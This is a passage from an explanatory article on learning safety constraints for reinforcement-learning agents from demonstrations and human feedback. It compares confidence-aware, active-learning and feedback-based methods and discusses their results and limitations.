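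Being able to measure the true cost can make a large difference when choosing a policy. Suppose eight settings produce policies whose costs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. Someone who measures the true cost and picks the safest policy can expect a cost of about 32, compared with 60 for picking at random.

Choosing a policy by its reward may be worse than choosing one at random. On PointCircle2, ICRL had a reward of 28.36 and a cost of 177.88 with its own settings, but a reward of 8.21 and a cost of 34.07 with VICRL's settings. A user who saw only the rewards would probably choose the first policy, which has about five times the cost.

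However, an unexpectedly high reward can be a warning, by the same inference that ICRL relies on. The PointGoal1 results fit this. In the seven of 20 learner results where the reward was higher than the demonstrator's, the costs were between 55 and 67. In the other 13, they were between 7 and 47.

Earning less reward than the demonstrator is only weak evidence that a learner is safe. On CarPush2, every learner earned less than the demonstrator, yet their costs ranged from 56 to 232. Earning more can be a false alarm, since the learner may have found a harmless shortcut that the expert overlooked.

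A user could also hold back some demonstrations and check whether the learned constraint accepts them. This would expose a constraint that is too strict but not one that is too loose, since a constraint that allowed everything would pass.

### Asking for a margin of safety

A user who can't count violations can at least ask for a stricter constraint. Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, present the method mentioned earlier that scores trajectories with a low quantile of a Beta distribution. It aims to learn a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one, with a probability that the user chooses:

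1. The user chooses a confidence level, such as 80%, and a minimum acceptable reward.
2. A network compares each of the policy's trajectories with every expert trajectory. Each comparison adds a fraction to a count of evidence that the trajectory is allowed and another to a count of evidence that it is forbidden.
3. The two counts define a Beta distribution. At 80% confidence, the trajectory's score is the value that the distribution exceeds with 80% probability.
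4. The policy trains against these scores, the network updates to make the demonstrations more likely, and the cycle repeats.
5. If the final policy earns too little reward, the user collects more demonstrations and starts again.

As demonstrations accumulate, safe behaviour scores higher, so the constraint loosens and the policy can gain more reward. On the simulated walker, with 80% confidence, the violation rate fell below 20% with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, and reward rose with each larger set. With 70% confidence, the rate fell below 30% on every robot except the pendulum. The pendulum may have been an unfair test, because the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every movement, while the boundary is only 0.015 from the centre. In another test on the walker, raising confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward.

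These results are encouraging, but they don't directly test the promised probability, which concerns how strict the constraint is. The researchers measured how often the policy broke the true limit, and a policy trained on a slightly loose constraint might break that limit in every episode or in none. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues also used 250 safe and 250 unsafe trajectories to check whether the method's probabilities were accurate. The probabilities were more accurate than VICRL's on four of the five robots, but this check again needed the true labels.

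Low reward signals that more demonstrations are needed, but poor training can also cause it. More seriously, if the experts break the rules, the learned constraint may be too loose and the reward high, so the user gets no warning. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that they assume infallible experts and can't guarantee zero violations. People provide only demonstrations and two choices, and the method recovers none of the missing information about which states are harmful.

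### Choosing which demonstrations to request

More demonstrations help most if they cover the places where the constraint is uncertain, as the trips to new goals on the toy map did. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, present an algorithm that looks for such informative trips:

1. Find the points where the expert's path presses against the unknown constraint. The KKT conditions identify points where the path can't be explained by the known objective and the known limits alone.
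2. Fit a Gaussian process to these points. This is a probability distribution over functions, so it gives both an estimate of the constraint at every point and a measure of uncertainty.
3. Draw several plausible constraints from this distribution. On the boundary of each, find the point where the uncertainty is greatest.
4. Choose a start and a goal so that the shortest safe path between them is likely to touch the boundary at that point.
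5. Ask the expert for a demonstration of that trip, add it to the data, and repeat.

For a simulated quadcopter and an hourglass-shaped obstacle, the learned constraint classified 99.2% of 27,000 test points correctly, compared with 94.2% when starts and goals were chosen randomly. That is about 220 errors instead of 1,560. For a simple wheeled vehicle and three other obstacles, accuracy was 99.6% to 100%, and 94.9% to 99.1% with random choice. Qiu and colleagues also found fewer errors with a real robot arm, but they don't give an accuracy figure.

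The algorithm needs a known objective, a model of how the system moves, and demonstrated paths that are at least locally optimal. The simulated demonstrations came from an optimiser that was given the obstacle, so the tests show little about how well the algorithm would learn from a hesitant or inconsistent person.

The requests can also be risky, because the algorithm required only a 55% estimated probability of safety for most starts and goals, and 30% for some starts. A person would have to be free to refuse, and a refusal would be useful evidence.

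The expert has to do more under this approach than with passive recording, but each demonstration can reveal more about where the boundary lies. The Gaussian process also shows the user where the constraint is still uncertain, without needing the true cost, though it doesn't show how harmful crossing the boundary would be.

### Asking people to judge the agent's behaviour

People can supply much more of the missing cost signal if they label what the agent does. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, alternate between collecting these labels and training the policy:

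1. The current policy acts and produces a batch of trajectories.
2. The algorithm selects trajectories that contain enough states unlike any that the evaluator has already judged.
3. The evaluator watches each selected trajectory and then labels it in segments. A segment counts as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state.
4. Every state in a segment receives the segment's label, and a classifier learns to predict these labels.
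5. The policy trains with PPO-Lagrangian, with a cost of 1 for each state that the classifier considers more likely unsafe than safe.

Labelling a 1,000-step episode in segments of 100 steps takes 10 labels instead of the 1,000 needed to label every step, but it makes some labels wrong. Suppose a harmless stretch of road before a dangerous junction appears in 30 safe segments and 50 unsafe ones. The ideal classifier gives the stretch a 37.5% probability of being safe, so the stretch receives a cost of 1.

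An unsafe state can't receive a cost of 0 in this way, because a careful evaluator marks every segment containing it as unsafe. The learned cost is therefore never lower than the true cost, and Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. The proof assumes perfect labels, an ideal classifier and feedback that covers every state. If the evaluator overlooks a hazard in more than half of the segments that contain it, the classifier may label the hazard as safe.

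Chirra and colleagues report performance comparable to training with the known cost on Safety-Gymnasium tasks and in simulated driving. The learned cost also worked for an agent with a different body, without any new feedback. The evaluator should have less work as training goes on, because the agent produces fewer unfamiliar trajectories.

This feedback covers states that a safe expert would never visit, and it lets the user count violations during training. It doesn't measure how serious each harm is, since every unsafe state has a cost of 1, and the user has to supply the cost limit. The agent also has to do something dangerous before anyone can label it, so early training needs a simulator.

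People can also use the same kind of judgement to test a finished policy, whatever method produced it. If someone watches 40 independent episodes and sees no violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 episodes without a violation, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Such a test doesn't depend on the demonstrations or the classifier, but it requires people who can recognise harm.
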